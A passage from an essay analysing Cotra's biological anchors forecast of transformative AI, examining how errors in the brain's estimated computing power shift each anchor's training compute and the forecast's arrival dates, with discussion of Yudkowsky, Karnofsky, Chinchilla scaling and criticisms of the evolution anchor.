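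This objection does not apply to the honeybee comparison, because a StarCraft AI from 2000 would have been much less impressive. But that comparison also depends the most on subjective judgment.

Schneider-Joseph's objection mainly implies that the range of plus or minus one order of magnitude is too narrow, and that direct measurements of AI systems should replace the comparisons wherever possible. It doesn't show whether the factor of ten is too high or too low.

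### Yudkowsky's case against any ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An archive of Alexander's blog quotes the central passage under *Moore's Law*.

Yudkowsky first argues that brains and chips use energy too differently for any comparison to mean much. Neurons use it to pump ions back across their membranes, while chips use it to drive currents that transistors switch on and off. But two systems that work differently can still be compared if they do the same task. For example, it makes sense to ask how much energy a kidney and a dialysis machine each need to clean the same blood. In 2020, brains and AI systems shared some tasks, such as recognising images, although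 nobody could say how much of the brain those tasks used.

He then makes the same argument about computation. Nobody knows how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own, so he argues that we shouldn't assume the two match ("an unknown key does not open an unknown lock"). Machines can work differently from animals, as cars move without contracting leg muscles and planes fly without flapping their wings.

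Cotra agrees that both quantities are very uncertain but, unlike Yudkowsky, assumes that they are correlated, so a brain figure ten times higher makes the model figure ten times higher too. That assumption is reasonable if difficult tasks require a lot of computation whatever the method, because a brain and an AI system would then face the same requirement. Christiano expected this to be true of at least some of the brain's tasks. But if the amount of computation depends mostly on how clever the method is, we can infer little about a machine from a brain that uses a different method.

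Yudkowsky's argument implies replacing the factor of ten with a much wider range, which need not be centred near the brain's compute. It also gives no reason to prefer a higher or a lower number.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky thinks the method is useful even if Yudkowsky is right about much of this. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts it with a climate model, which estimates every major influence on temperature and combines them into a prediction. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to create suitable training tasks. Karnofsky doesn't expect anyone to build transformative AI the way the model describes, with one enormous training run based on trial and error.

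Karnofsky uses Cotra's projections to judge which arrival dates for transformative AI would be surprising. Under those projections, by 2060 somebody could afford some of the largest training runs one could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a human brain and tasks that take enormous computation to attempt even once. Researchers would also have had about 40 years to find a better approach. Karnofsky would therefore be "at least mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. He would normally translate mild surprise into a 60% or 65% chance that it will have arrived, but he lowers his estimate to 50% because he thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who predicts such a large change.

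*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra making a similar argument that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may take it or a cheaper one. The estimate can then serve as a soft upper bound even if the first AGI doesn't use computation the way a brain does.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. A method that needs a lot of computation sets an upper bound only if it works, and he thought this one probably wouldn't. He suspected that a network with GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated for human intelligence, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky agreed that the exact architecture might fail, but thought something fairly close to it would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. Alexander's review found that, by 2026, the scaling trends had mostly held.

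If the forecast is treated as an upper bound, overestimating the AI model's compute only loosens the bound, but underestimating it can make the bound false. Someone who wanted a safe bound would therefore choose a factor near the top of Cotra's range, perhaps 300. Ten is her central estimate, so by her estimate the true factor is about as likely to be above ten as below it. Karnofsky's bound is cautious mainly because of its other assumptions, such as very long training tasks.

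Cotra herself treats her probabilities as a rough central estimate, not a bound. In the passages Karnofsky quotes, she recommends reading them that way after giving reasons they might be too low and adjusting for considerations on the other side. Karnofsky's reply therefore defends one use of her model but doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection to using the factor of ten as a best guess.

### Are brains more efficient than computers?

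People often say that the brain is far more efficient than any computer. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, this was true of 2020 hardware in energy per operation. The brain would be about 150 times as efficient as a V100 and more than 3,000 times as efficient as Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which delivers about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s on 30 megawatts.

Neither number determines how many FLOP a model needs. Energy use is also a weak reason to expect AI to arrive late. A machine that used 10,000 times the brain's power would draw 200 kilowatts. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $10 an hour, which is less than many people earn.

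Comparisons of power can also mislead because chips work faster than people. An AI chip that draws 35 times as much power as a brain but writes a hundred times as fast uses about a third as much energy per word, though the words may not be equally good.

The dispute that affects the model figure is about software efficiency, meaning how much a brain or a program achieves with each operation. Yudkowsky, as quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, thinks the brain's software is less than 1% as efficient as the theoretical maximum. He also points out that neurons and synapses are 500,000 times further from the physical limit on energy efficiency than ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel. He thinks this makes it unlikely that the brain uses computation as efficiently as possible.

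Karnofsky takes this to mean that AGI would use software well over a hundred times as efficient as the brain's, and he wouldn't bet on that if AGI arrives in the coming decades. He doesn't deny that such software is possible. A low theoretical minimum leaves room for improvement, but the builders of the first transformative model may not get near it, just as the V100's designers couldn't match the brain's energy efficiency even though physics allows it.

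The opposite view is that the brain is close to the best that physics allows, at least for a computer made of cells. Even if its energy use is close to that limit, its algorithms could still be wasteful. If its algorithms were also close to optimal, no AI design could do much better, and the model figure could be lower than the brain figure only because the model has fewer tasks to perform.

Keeping Cotra's brain figure and her tenfold saving fixed, the positions imply very different adjustments:

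| Efficiency of AI software compared with the brain's | Net adjustment to the brain figure | Model figure (FLOP per subjective second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 orders of magnitude worse (top of Cotra's range) | × 300 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 2 orders worse (Cotra in the interview) | × 10 | 10^16 |
| 1.5 orders worse (bottom of Cotra's range) | × 3 | 3 × 10^15 |
| Equal | ÷ 10 | 10^14 |
| 2 orders better (the case Karnofsky wouldn't bet on) | ÷ 1,000 | 10^12 |

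If AI software is one order of magnitude worse than the brain's, the saving and the penalty cancel, and the model needs the same 10^15 FLOP/s as the brain. The adjustment raises the estimate only if the software is worse than that, and otherwise lowers it. Cotra's central estimate is only one order of magnitude from this break-even point, so someone could accept that evolution has produced better designs than humans have and still think that a transformative model needs no more computation than a brain.

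Efficiency can also mean how much experience a system needs in order to learn. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading, so present methods seem to need much more experience than people do. Some of this gap may be misleading, because evolution had already shaped the brain before the person read anything. Needing more data increases the compute needed for training but doesn't necessarily require a larger model. Cotra already uses the record of existing networks to estimate how much data a model needs, so raising the factor of ten because machines learn slowly would count the same weakness twice.

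## How each of the six anchors uses the figure

The brain figure and the tenfold adjustment affect the forecast only through the six anchors, which depend on them to different degrees. An anchor's elasticity is the number of orders of magnitude its training compute rises when the brain figure rises tenfold. The elasticity is 1 if training compute also rises tenfold, 2 if it rises a hundredfold, and 0 if it doesn't change. These comparisons keep the model figure at ten times the brain figure, so an error in the brain figure changes the model figure by the same factor.

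### Neural network anchors

The three neural network anchors carry 65 of the 90 percentage points that Cotra gives to the anchors. All three use the same formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8

F is the model figure, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^0.8 is the number of data points needed to train the model, where each data point is one horizon's worth of experience. Cotra sets the constant K at 1,700 in a worked example. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of parameters increases the data needed by only about 74%.

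The number of parameters also comes from F. Cotra's ranges for FLOP per pass and passes per second imply that a network performs 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. The geometric midpoint of that range is 10. Cotra chose about 30 because she expected researchers to favor networks with fewer parameters, which need less data. Dividing 10^16 by 30 gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than her count of the synapses in a human brain.

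With these values, K × P^0.8 is about 7 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives 7 × 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon.

F therefore enters the formula twice, once directly and once through P, which is F divided by 30. P^0.8 grows in proportion to F^0.8, so the whole product grows in proportion to F^1.8, an elasticity of 1.8. A tenfold increase in the brain figure thus raises training compute about 63-fold. Cotra rounds 1.8 up when she says that one order of magnitude in the model figure moves training compute by about two orders of magnitude.

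### The three horizons

The short, medium and long horizon anchors have horizon lengths with midpoints of about 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year. Multiplying each midpoint, in seconds, by 7 × 10^30 gives roughly 2 × 10^32, 2 × 10^35 and 2 × 10^38 FLOP. Cotra reports lower medians of about 10^31, 3 × 10^34 and 10^38. They needn't match these products because she took them from probability distributions over all the inputs. She gives the three anchors weights of 20%, 30% and 15%. Epoch AI's summary differs slightly, with a median of 10^32 and a weight of 15% for the short horizon, and a median of 10^37 and a weight of 20% for the long one.

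The horizon length doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s, so all three anchors have the same elasticity. Cotra considers the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Her case for a long one starts from how slowly present methods learn. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while human professionals train for a few years. A model that could take over jobs across the economy would have to learn new skills about as fast as people do, and she expects this to require meta-learning, in which the training process selects models for their ability to learn. Natural selection did something similar with animals, and it needed a generation, which lasted months or years, to test whether one variant learned better than another. Each data point for the model might take a similar length of subjective time.

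People can also shorten the horizon by rewarding a model for behaviour that they expect to help later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Or a model can learn short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Sometimes short-term skills are enough by themselves. OpenAI's program for the combat game Dota became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

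Cotra gives an example in which a fixed fraction of the training data covers the shortest tasks, the same fraction of what remains covers the next shortest, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The effective horizon is about 4.4 years if the fraction is 0.2 and 15 minutes if it is 0.8. Training compute differs by about five orders of magnitude between these two cases. An error of nearly three orders of magnitude in the brain figure would change training compute by the same amount.

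The medium horizon gets the most weight because Cotra thinks such shortcuts could plausibly cut two or three orders of magnitude, bringing a horizon of months down to hours or days. The short horizon gets 20% partly because several researchers told her that learning to predict what happens next might account for most of the training computation. She regards the long horizon as a "naive default" that errs on the side of caution.

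### Whether the elasticity is 1.8 or 2

Later research suggests that the exponent of 0.8 is too low. In 2022, DeepMind researchers trained over 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that the best way to use a larger compute budget is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as their earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and did better on a wide range of tasks.

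If data grow in proportion to parameters, the exponent becomes 1 and the elasticity becomes 2. In a discussion started by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton calculated that a model 100,000 times larger than models at the time would need ten times as much training compute as Cotra's formula implied, since 100,000^0.2 is 10.

The exact exponent is not settled, but the doubts about it are limited. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a published graph. It found that one of the original fits disagreed both with DeepMind's other methods and with a new fit to the reconstructed data, which suggests that the problem lies in that fit rather than in the general rule. The choice between 1.8 and 2 matters little, because a tenfold error has a 63-fold effect with the first and a hundredfold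 effect with the second. nostalgebraist points out that Cotra had used a broad distribution for the exponent, with substantial weight on values of 1 or more.

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, suggested that Chinchilla should make people expect powerful AI sooner, since it showed how to get the same performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed about the real world but replied that the result makes Cotra's forecast later under the neural network anchors. Her formula takes the model's size from the brain figure, so a finding that models of that size should train on more data raises the estimated training compute. The formula doesn't account for the possibility that a smaller model might now be good enough. Kokotajlo proposed lowering the estimated number of parameters, which means overriding the size implied by the brain figure.

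The elasticity also depends on the ratio of 30 FLOP per parameter, which Cotra takes from existing neural networks. Suppose the brain figure is ten times too low because each synapse does ten times as much computation as she assumed. The number of synapses would be unchanged, so if parameters correspond to synapses, the model might need no more parameters or data, and training compute would rise only tenfold. Cotra's formula would still add parameters because it keeps the ratio fixed. She acknowledges that other ratios are possible. The chess computer Deep Blue did a great deal of computation with few learned parameters, while the language model GShard used only a small fraction of its parameters in each pass. An elasticity of 1.8 is correct for her formula, but it may exaggerate the effect of an error in the computation per synapse.

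### Genome anchor

The genome anchor uses the same formula but fixes the number of parameters at 7.5 × 10^8, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes that contain instructions for growing brains, rather than through all possible brains, and engineers might be able to do the same.

With so few parameters, the model needs about 2 × 10^10 data points. Cotra assumes each takes between one and 32 subjective years, with a midpoint of about five, because the model is supposed to acquire an ability that evolution selected for over generations. Multiplying the number of data points by five years in seconds and by 10^16 FLOP/s gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Her median, again from full distributions, is 3 × 10^33 FLOP, and she gives the anchor a weight of 10%.

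The size of the genome doesn't depend on the brain's computing power, so F enters the calculation only once and the elasticity is 1.

Taken literally, this anchor describes a very strange network that performs about 13 million FLOP per parameter per second instead of 30. Cotra doubts that researchers could design one quickly. She finds it more plausible that the model would be an ordinary large network and that the genome indicates how many long data points its training would need. The network would also need short data points for the rest of its 3 × 10^14 parameters. At one second each, these would add about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, less than 1% of the anchor's median, so the elasticity is still very close to 1.

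Cotra checks the genome anchor against a smaller problem, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour and a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain. A mouse has about 10^12 synapses, so at one FLOP per synapse per second its brain runs at 10^12 FLOP/s, and the model runs at 10^11 with about 3 × 10^9 parameters. The neural network formula gives:

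10^11 × 3,600 × 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

(Her report gives 10^11 as the number of parameters, but her answer matches 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this costs about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it by 2020.

Mice have about as much DNA as people. If the genome determined the amount of data, the model would need 7.5 × 10^8 data points at one per parameter, and training would cost less than $3 million. Many companies could have afforded this, yet no such model existed, which Cotra counts as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

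This evidence also depends on the allowance of one FLOP per synapse per second. If a mouse's synapses needed a hundred times as much, the cheap version would cost nearly $300 million, and its absence would hardly be surprising. An error in the allowance could therefore change both the genome anchor's training compute and the weight the anchor deserves, but the elasticity measures only the effect on training compute.

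### Lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor starts from the brain figure itself:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years, roughly when Cotra expects an intelligent person to reach peak productivity. The total compute over that time is only about ten times what AlphaStar used, so she multiplies it by 1,000, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary.

One reason for raising the total is that existing models need far more experience than a person gets. If a lifetime is a billion seconds, GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes of reading, the Dota program on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar on 10,000. Evolution may also give a child knowledge that a network would have to learn, such as what faces look like. Finally, a lifetime of learning is more like manufacturing something than running it, and human designs did worst on manufacturing in Christiano's comparisons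 with nature.

Multiplying by 1,000 gives a median of 10^27 FLOP, but the distribution is so wide that much of it covers amounts of compute companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra reasoned that if that were enough, somebody would probably have trained a transformative model by then, or at least a very profitable one. She therefore ruled out everything below the 10^23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to about 10^28 FLOP. It also removed about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's probability and had almost no effect on the other anchors. The lifetime anchor's final weight is 5%.

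The elasticity is 1, because the brain figure enters the calculation once and neither the 32 years nor the factor of 1,000 depends on it. The correction for affordable amounts lowers the elasticity slightly. If the brain figure were ten times lower, more of the distribution would fall in the range that Cotra cut back, so the final median would drop by somewhat less than a factor of ten.

An error in the tenfold adjustment alone would not change the lifetime anchor, which uses a factor of 1,000 instead. The anchor is most likely to be right if the model figure is badly wrong. Cotra thinks so little training compute would most plausibly suffice if a transformative model needed only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per subjective second and had a horizon of one to ten seconds. The model figure would then be 10,000 to 100,000 times too high. Otherwise, researchers would have to make a very large network learn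 almost as efficiently as a child, which she also considers unlikely.

### Evolution anchor

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimates how much computation all nervous systems have done since neurons first appeared:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 creatures × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

The number of creatures is based on nematodes, tiny worms of which 10^20 to 10^22 are alive at any time. Each worm is assigned 10^4 FLOP/s, using the same assumption of one FLOP per synapse per second as the human figure. Together, the worms perform about 10^25 FLOP/s.

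Human brains are not part of this product, although Cotra compares the two. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the worms. But people have been this numerous for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary history. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each of their brains had run at that rate for a billion seconds, the total would be 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the anchor. Even a thousandfold error in the human figure would barely change the anchor, so the elasticity is 0.

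But it is 1 if the error is in the allowance per synapse. If synapses in both worms and people need ten FLOP per second instead of one, the anchor rises to 10^42.

Cotra treats the evolution anchor almost as an upper bound, with about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough. AlphaStar used less compute than all the worms in her estimate perform in a second, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. Evolution was also wasteful. Population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, not on how many were needed to find better brains, and survival often depended on luck. These arguments suggest that the anchor should be lower, but she left it at 10^41 and gave it a weight of 10%. One reason was that lowering it by several orders of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed odd because evolution is supposed to be the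 less efficient method.

The same thing could happen if the human figure is too low. The long-horizon anchor is three orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor and has an elasticity of 1.8, so it would reach the evolution anchor if the human figure were about 50 times too low, an error well within Carlsmith's range. The evolution anchor is a reliable upper bound only if the human figure isn't much too low, or if the worm's figure is too low as well.

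### Criticism of the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected the main objections to this anchor and estimated how far each would move it. They distinguished the computation that evolution did from the computation people would need to rerun it. The most common objection is that Cotra left out the environment. It applies to rerunning evolution, because animals evolved by interacting with the world and with one another, so a simulation would need a world for them to live in.

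The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested using two existing simulations to estimate how much compute simulating the environment would take. The hardware for the game Minecraft runs at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer simulation of the atmosphere ran at about 4 × 10^13. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running either for the whole of evolution would add between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But this assumes that one simulation would be enough for every creature on Earth. If each of the 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The environment could therefore take a trivial or an enormous amount of compute, depending on how detailed it must be for intelligence to evolve, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on this question before giving up.

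The blogger meanderingmoose proposed simulating every atom. The estimate assumes one FLOP per atom per second, 10^10 people, 10^28 atoms per person and a factor of a million for the rest of nature, for a total of 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is much too low and the factor of a million arbitrary. They also doubt that every atom in a body mattered to the evolution of intelligence.

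Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, started from energy instead. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight per year. By Landauer's principle, that would be enough to erase 10^47 bits per year at the temperature of outer space. He then reduced this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because a FLOP erases many bits, real systems are far from the physical limit, most sunlight never reaches a living thing, and the Earth is about a hundred times warmer than space. Over a billion years, what remains comes to 10^45 FLOP. (The retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives 10^45 as the evolution anchor itself, but Cotra's number is 10^41.)

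Another objection is that the Earth may have been lucky. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so we can't infer from our own history how often evolution fails to produce it. Erdil estimated that correcting for this might raise the anchor by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10^47, but it's also possible that no correction is needed. In the model he used, the improbable steps are spread fairly evenly over the Earth's history, and the last would have come about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, they depended little on luck.

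Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety, argued for giving the evolution anchor a weight of only 3%, rather than raising its estimate, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient compared with modern training. Like other critics, Jennifer Lin thought the estimate might be too low, but her reason was that evolution searched through a much larger variety of brain designs than present-day networks offer. She didn't say how much higher it should be.

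None of these proposals uses the human brain figure, but the new estimate by Ahuja and Schmidt does. They accepted Erdil's energy budget but replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being, arguing that the average joule of sunlight surely does less computing than a joule spent by a person. They got an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the energy in a person's food, and 6 × 10^40 using the brain's energy alone. Both bounds are a little below Cotra's estimate.

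These bounds are hard to reproduce. A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, which would give 2 × 10^47 FLOP at that efficiency. Ahuja and Schmidt's written explanation doesn't account for the gap of more than six orders of magnitude between this total and their bounds, so their result is a poor reason to lower the anchor. Their method also gives the evolution anchor an elasticity of 1 with respect to the human figure, because if the brain does ten times as much computation on the same energy, the estimated FLOP per joule of sunlight is also ten times as high.

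### The anchors together

The anchors' average elasticity, weighted by each anchor's share of the 90%, is about 1.5 if only the human figure is wrong and about 1.6 if the allowance per synapse is wrong. The 10% that Cotra keeps outside the anchors doesn't depend on the brain figure.

The average probably understates the effect on the median forecast. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the results. The median therefore behaves much like that anchor, which has an elasticity of 1.8.

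| Anchor | Weight | Median training compute (FLOP) | Elasticity if only the human figure is wrong | Elasticity if the allowance per synapse is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 (10^27 before the cut) | 1 | 1 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 20% | 10^31 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 1 | 1 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 15% | 10^38 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
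| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 0 | 1 |

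## What an error in the figure does to training compute and dates

Counting spikes at synapses gives an estimate of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, two orders of magnitude either side of Cotra's 10^15. To show the effect of an error within that range, this section assumes the true brain figure is 10^13, 10^14, 10^16 or 10^17. It keeps the model figure at ten times the brain figure and leaves the rest of the forecast, including the anchor weights, as Cotra set it.

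### Training compute

Cotra didn't publish a table of these cases, but one can be calculated from the medians in Part 3 of the report and the anchors' elasticities. For example, the medium-horizon anchor has an elasticity of 1.8, so lowering the brain figure by two orders of magnitude lowers the anchor's training compute by 3.6 orders, from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 8 × 10^30.

| Anchor | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^15 (Cotra) | Brain at 10^16 | Brain at 10^17 |
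|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before the cut | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^29 | 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 | 4 × 10^34 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^33 | 3 × 10^34 | 3 × 10^35 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 8 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^36 | 10^38 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2 × 10^36 | 10^38 | 6 × 10^39 | 4 × 10^41 |
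| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 |

For the neural network anchors, a hundredfold error in the brain-compute figure changes the estimated training compute about as much as choosing an adjacent horizon category. If the brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, the medium-horizon anchor requires the 10^38 FLOP that Cotra expected for the long-horizon one, and the short-horizon anchor requires about what she expected for the medium-horizon one.

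If the brain's compute is 10^17 FLOP/s rather than 10^16, the long-horizon anchor also exceeds the evolution anchor. The exception is if the error comes from the compute assumed per synapse, because correcting it would raise the evolution anchor to 10^43 FLOP.

### The amounts Cotra ruled out

The table overstates the effect of a low brain figure because it leaves out Cotra's reduction in the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020. She kept none of the original probability at 10^23 FLOP and all of it at 10^27, with the share rising by 25 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

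For the lifetime anchor, a bell curve over orders of magnitude with a standard deviation of three can replace Cotra's more complicated distribution, because it gives nearly the same results after the cut. If the brain figure is a hundred times lower, the curve centres on 10^25. The cut then removes half of its probability and leaves a median of about 10^27, which is only about ten times lower than Cotra's 10^28.

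The cut would also remove more of the short-horizon anchor's probability, about 30% instead of 10%, if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s. That anchor's median would then be close to the lifetime anchor's original median.

Cotra also counted lost probability as a reason to trust an anchor less. With a lower brain figure, she would probably have given the lifetime and short-horizon anchors less weight, so keeping their weights fixed overstates how much a low figure matters. The absence of transformative AI in 2020 is also some evidence against a low figure, because that absence would be more surprising if 10^13 FLOP/s were enough to match a brain.

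### How many years an order of magnitude takes

The number of years that an error adds or removes depends on how quickly affordable compute grows. In orders of magnitude per year, Cotra's trends in prices (halving every 2.5 years), spending (doubling every two) and algorithms (halving the requirement every two to three) add up to:

0.12 + 0.15 + (0.10 to 0.15) ≈ 0.4

At this rate, one order of magnitude takes about two and a half years. A tenfold error in the brain figure would therefore move the genome anchor, and the lifetime anchor before the cut, by two to three years. It would move a neural network anchor by four to five years, because that anchor's training compute changes by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

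These numbers apply only while all three trends continue, and Cotra puts a limit on each. She assumed a $1 billion training run in 2025. From there, spending would reach its limit of 1% of GDP in about 2042, at roughly $400 billion, and then grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year. Compute would stop getting cheaper in the late 2070s, at 10^24 FLOP per dollar.

Cotra limited algorithmic improvement to two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, three for the genome and medium-horizon anchors, four for the long-horizon anchor and five for the evolution anchor. In a passage Hadshar quotes, she explains that anchors with low compute requirements have lower limits because a training method that already needs little compute should be harder to improve. If the medium-horizon requirement halves every two years from 2020, it reaches its limit by about 2040.

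After 2042, progress toward the medium-horizon anchor therefore comes only from falling prices and economic growth. Together they add about 0.13 orders of magnitude per year, a third of the earlier rate, and a tenfold error in the brain figure takes more than 13 years to offset.

The calculation of dates starts from Cotra's 2020 forecast that $1 billion would buy 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. The table gives the year in which each anchor's median becomes affordable if every trend continues at its full rate until it reaches its limit.

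| Anchor | Brain at 10^13 | Brain at 10^14 | Brain at 10^15 (Cotra) | Brain at 10^16 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2052 |
| Genome | 2036 | 2039 | 2042 | 2046 | 2051 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2033 | 2037 | 2043 | 2057 | 2070 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2041 | 2049 | 2062 | 2076 | after 2100 |
| Evolution | 2077 | 2077 | 2077 | 2077 | 2077 |

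(The cut would delay the earliest date for the short horizon from 2025 to about 2030. The lifetime anchor is missing because its median becomes affordable by the early 2030s in every case.)

For the medium horizon, a brain figure ten times lower brings the date forward by six years, while one ten times higher delays it by 14. A figure 100 times lower brings it forward by ten years, and one 100 times higher delays it by 27. The change would be less abrupt in Cotra's own model, where spending growth slows gradually as it approaches the limit, but the asymmetry would remain.

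The later dates are also the least reliable. Cotra thought her price forecast was most solid until about 2040 and "substantially more murky" after that. She would also have bet that compute would eventually become cheaper than her limit allows, perhaps through optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. If so, a high brain figure would delay the dates by fewer years than the table shows.

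### The forecast as a whole

The date people quote combines all six anchors, but its median follows the medium-horizon anchor because of how Cotra weighted them. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, which have lower medians, get 35% of the weight in total. The long-horizon and evolution anchors, plus the 10% she kept outside the anchors, get another 35%. The medium-horizon anchor gets the 30% in between, so if the distributions didn't overlap, the overall median would equal the medium-horizon median.

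The anchors overlap, so combining them requires an assumption about their widths. This estimate treats each anchor as a bell curve over orders of magnitude of compute, with a standard deviation of 3 for the lifetime and genome anchors, 4.5 for the neural network anchors and 5 for evolution. These widths roughly reproduce the shares of probability that Cotra's cut removed. With the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s, they give a 13% chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, 51% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Cotra's results were 8%, 47% and 78%, so the approximation is crude but close enough to show the size of the effect.

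| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 69% | 2037 |
| 10^14 | 61% | 2041 |
| 10^15 | 51% | 2048 |
| 10^16 | 41% | 2059 |
| 10^17 | 31% | 2070 |

Each tenfold change in the brain figure shifts the chance for 2050 by about ten percentage points. The median moves seven years earlier if the figure is ten times lower and eleven years later if it is ten times higher. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the delay is 22 years with the anchors combined, compared with 27 years for the medium-horizon anchor alone.

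People often confuse the two figures. Someone who took 10^16 FLOP/s as the brain's own computing power and then applied Cotra's tenfold adjustment would get a median date about ten years too late.

### If affordable compute grows faster

The date shifts in these tables would be smaller if affordable compute grew faster than Cotra assumed, and so far it has. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) has grown about 10.7-fold per year. At this rate, a tenfold error in the brain figure moves a neural network anchor by 21 months and the genome anchor by a year.

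According to the same retrospective, Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold per year, faster than the 2.5-fold implied by her long-run trends. The difference probably arises because, as Epoch AI notes, she expected training runs to grow unusually fast between 2020 and 2025 and then slow down. At 3.6-fold per year, the delay for a neural network anchor would be a little over three years.

The 21-month figure can't hold for long, however. Better algorithms account for a factor of 3.0 in the 10.7-fold annual growth, and additional compute accounts for 3.6. If prices keep halving every 2.5 years, they contribute only a factor of 1.3 to the additional compute, and larger budgets and longer training runs have to contribute the remaining 2.7. If larger budgets alone contributed that 2.7, starting at $1 billion, they would reach 1% of American GDP in five or six years. An error in the brain figure therefore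 changes the date little if the training requirement can be met while spending is still growing this fast. If it can't, growth slows before anyone can afford the training run, and each order of magnitude again takes years.

Two published revisions show how much the growth assumptions matter. In 2023, Tom Davidson updated Cotra's model to allow AI to speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements, and using the measured growth rates in the model moved its date to 2030. That 13-year shift is larger than the one the table above gives for a hundredfold reduction in the brain figure.

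### If affordable compute grows more slowly

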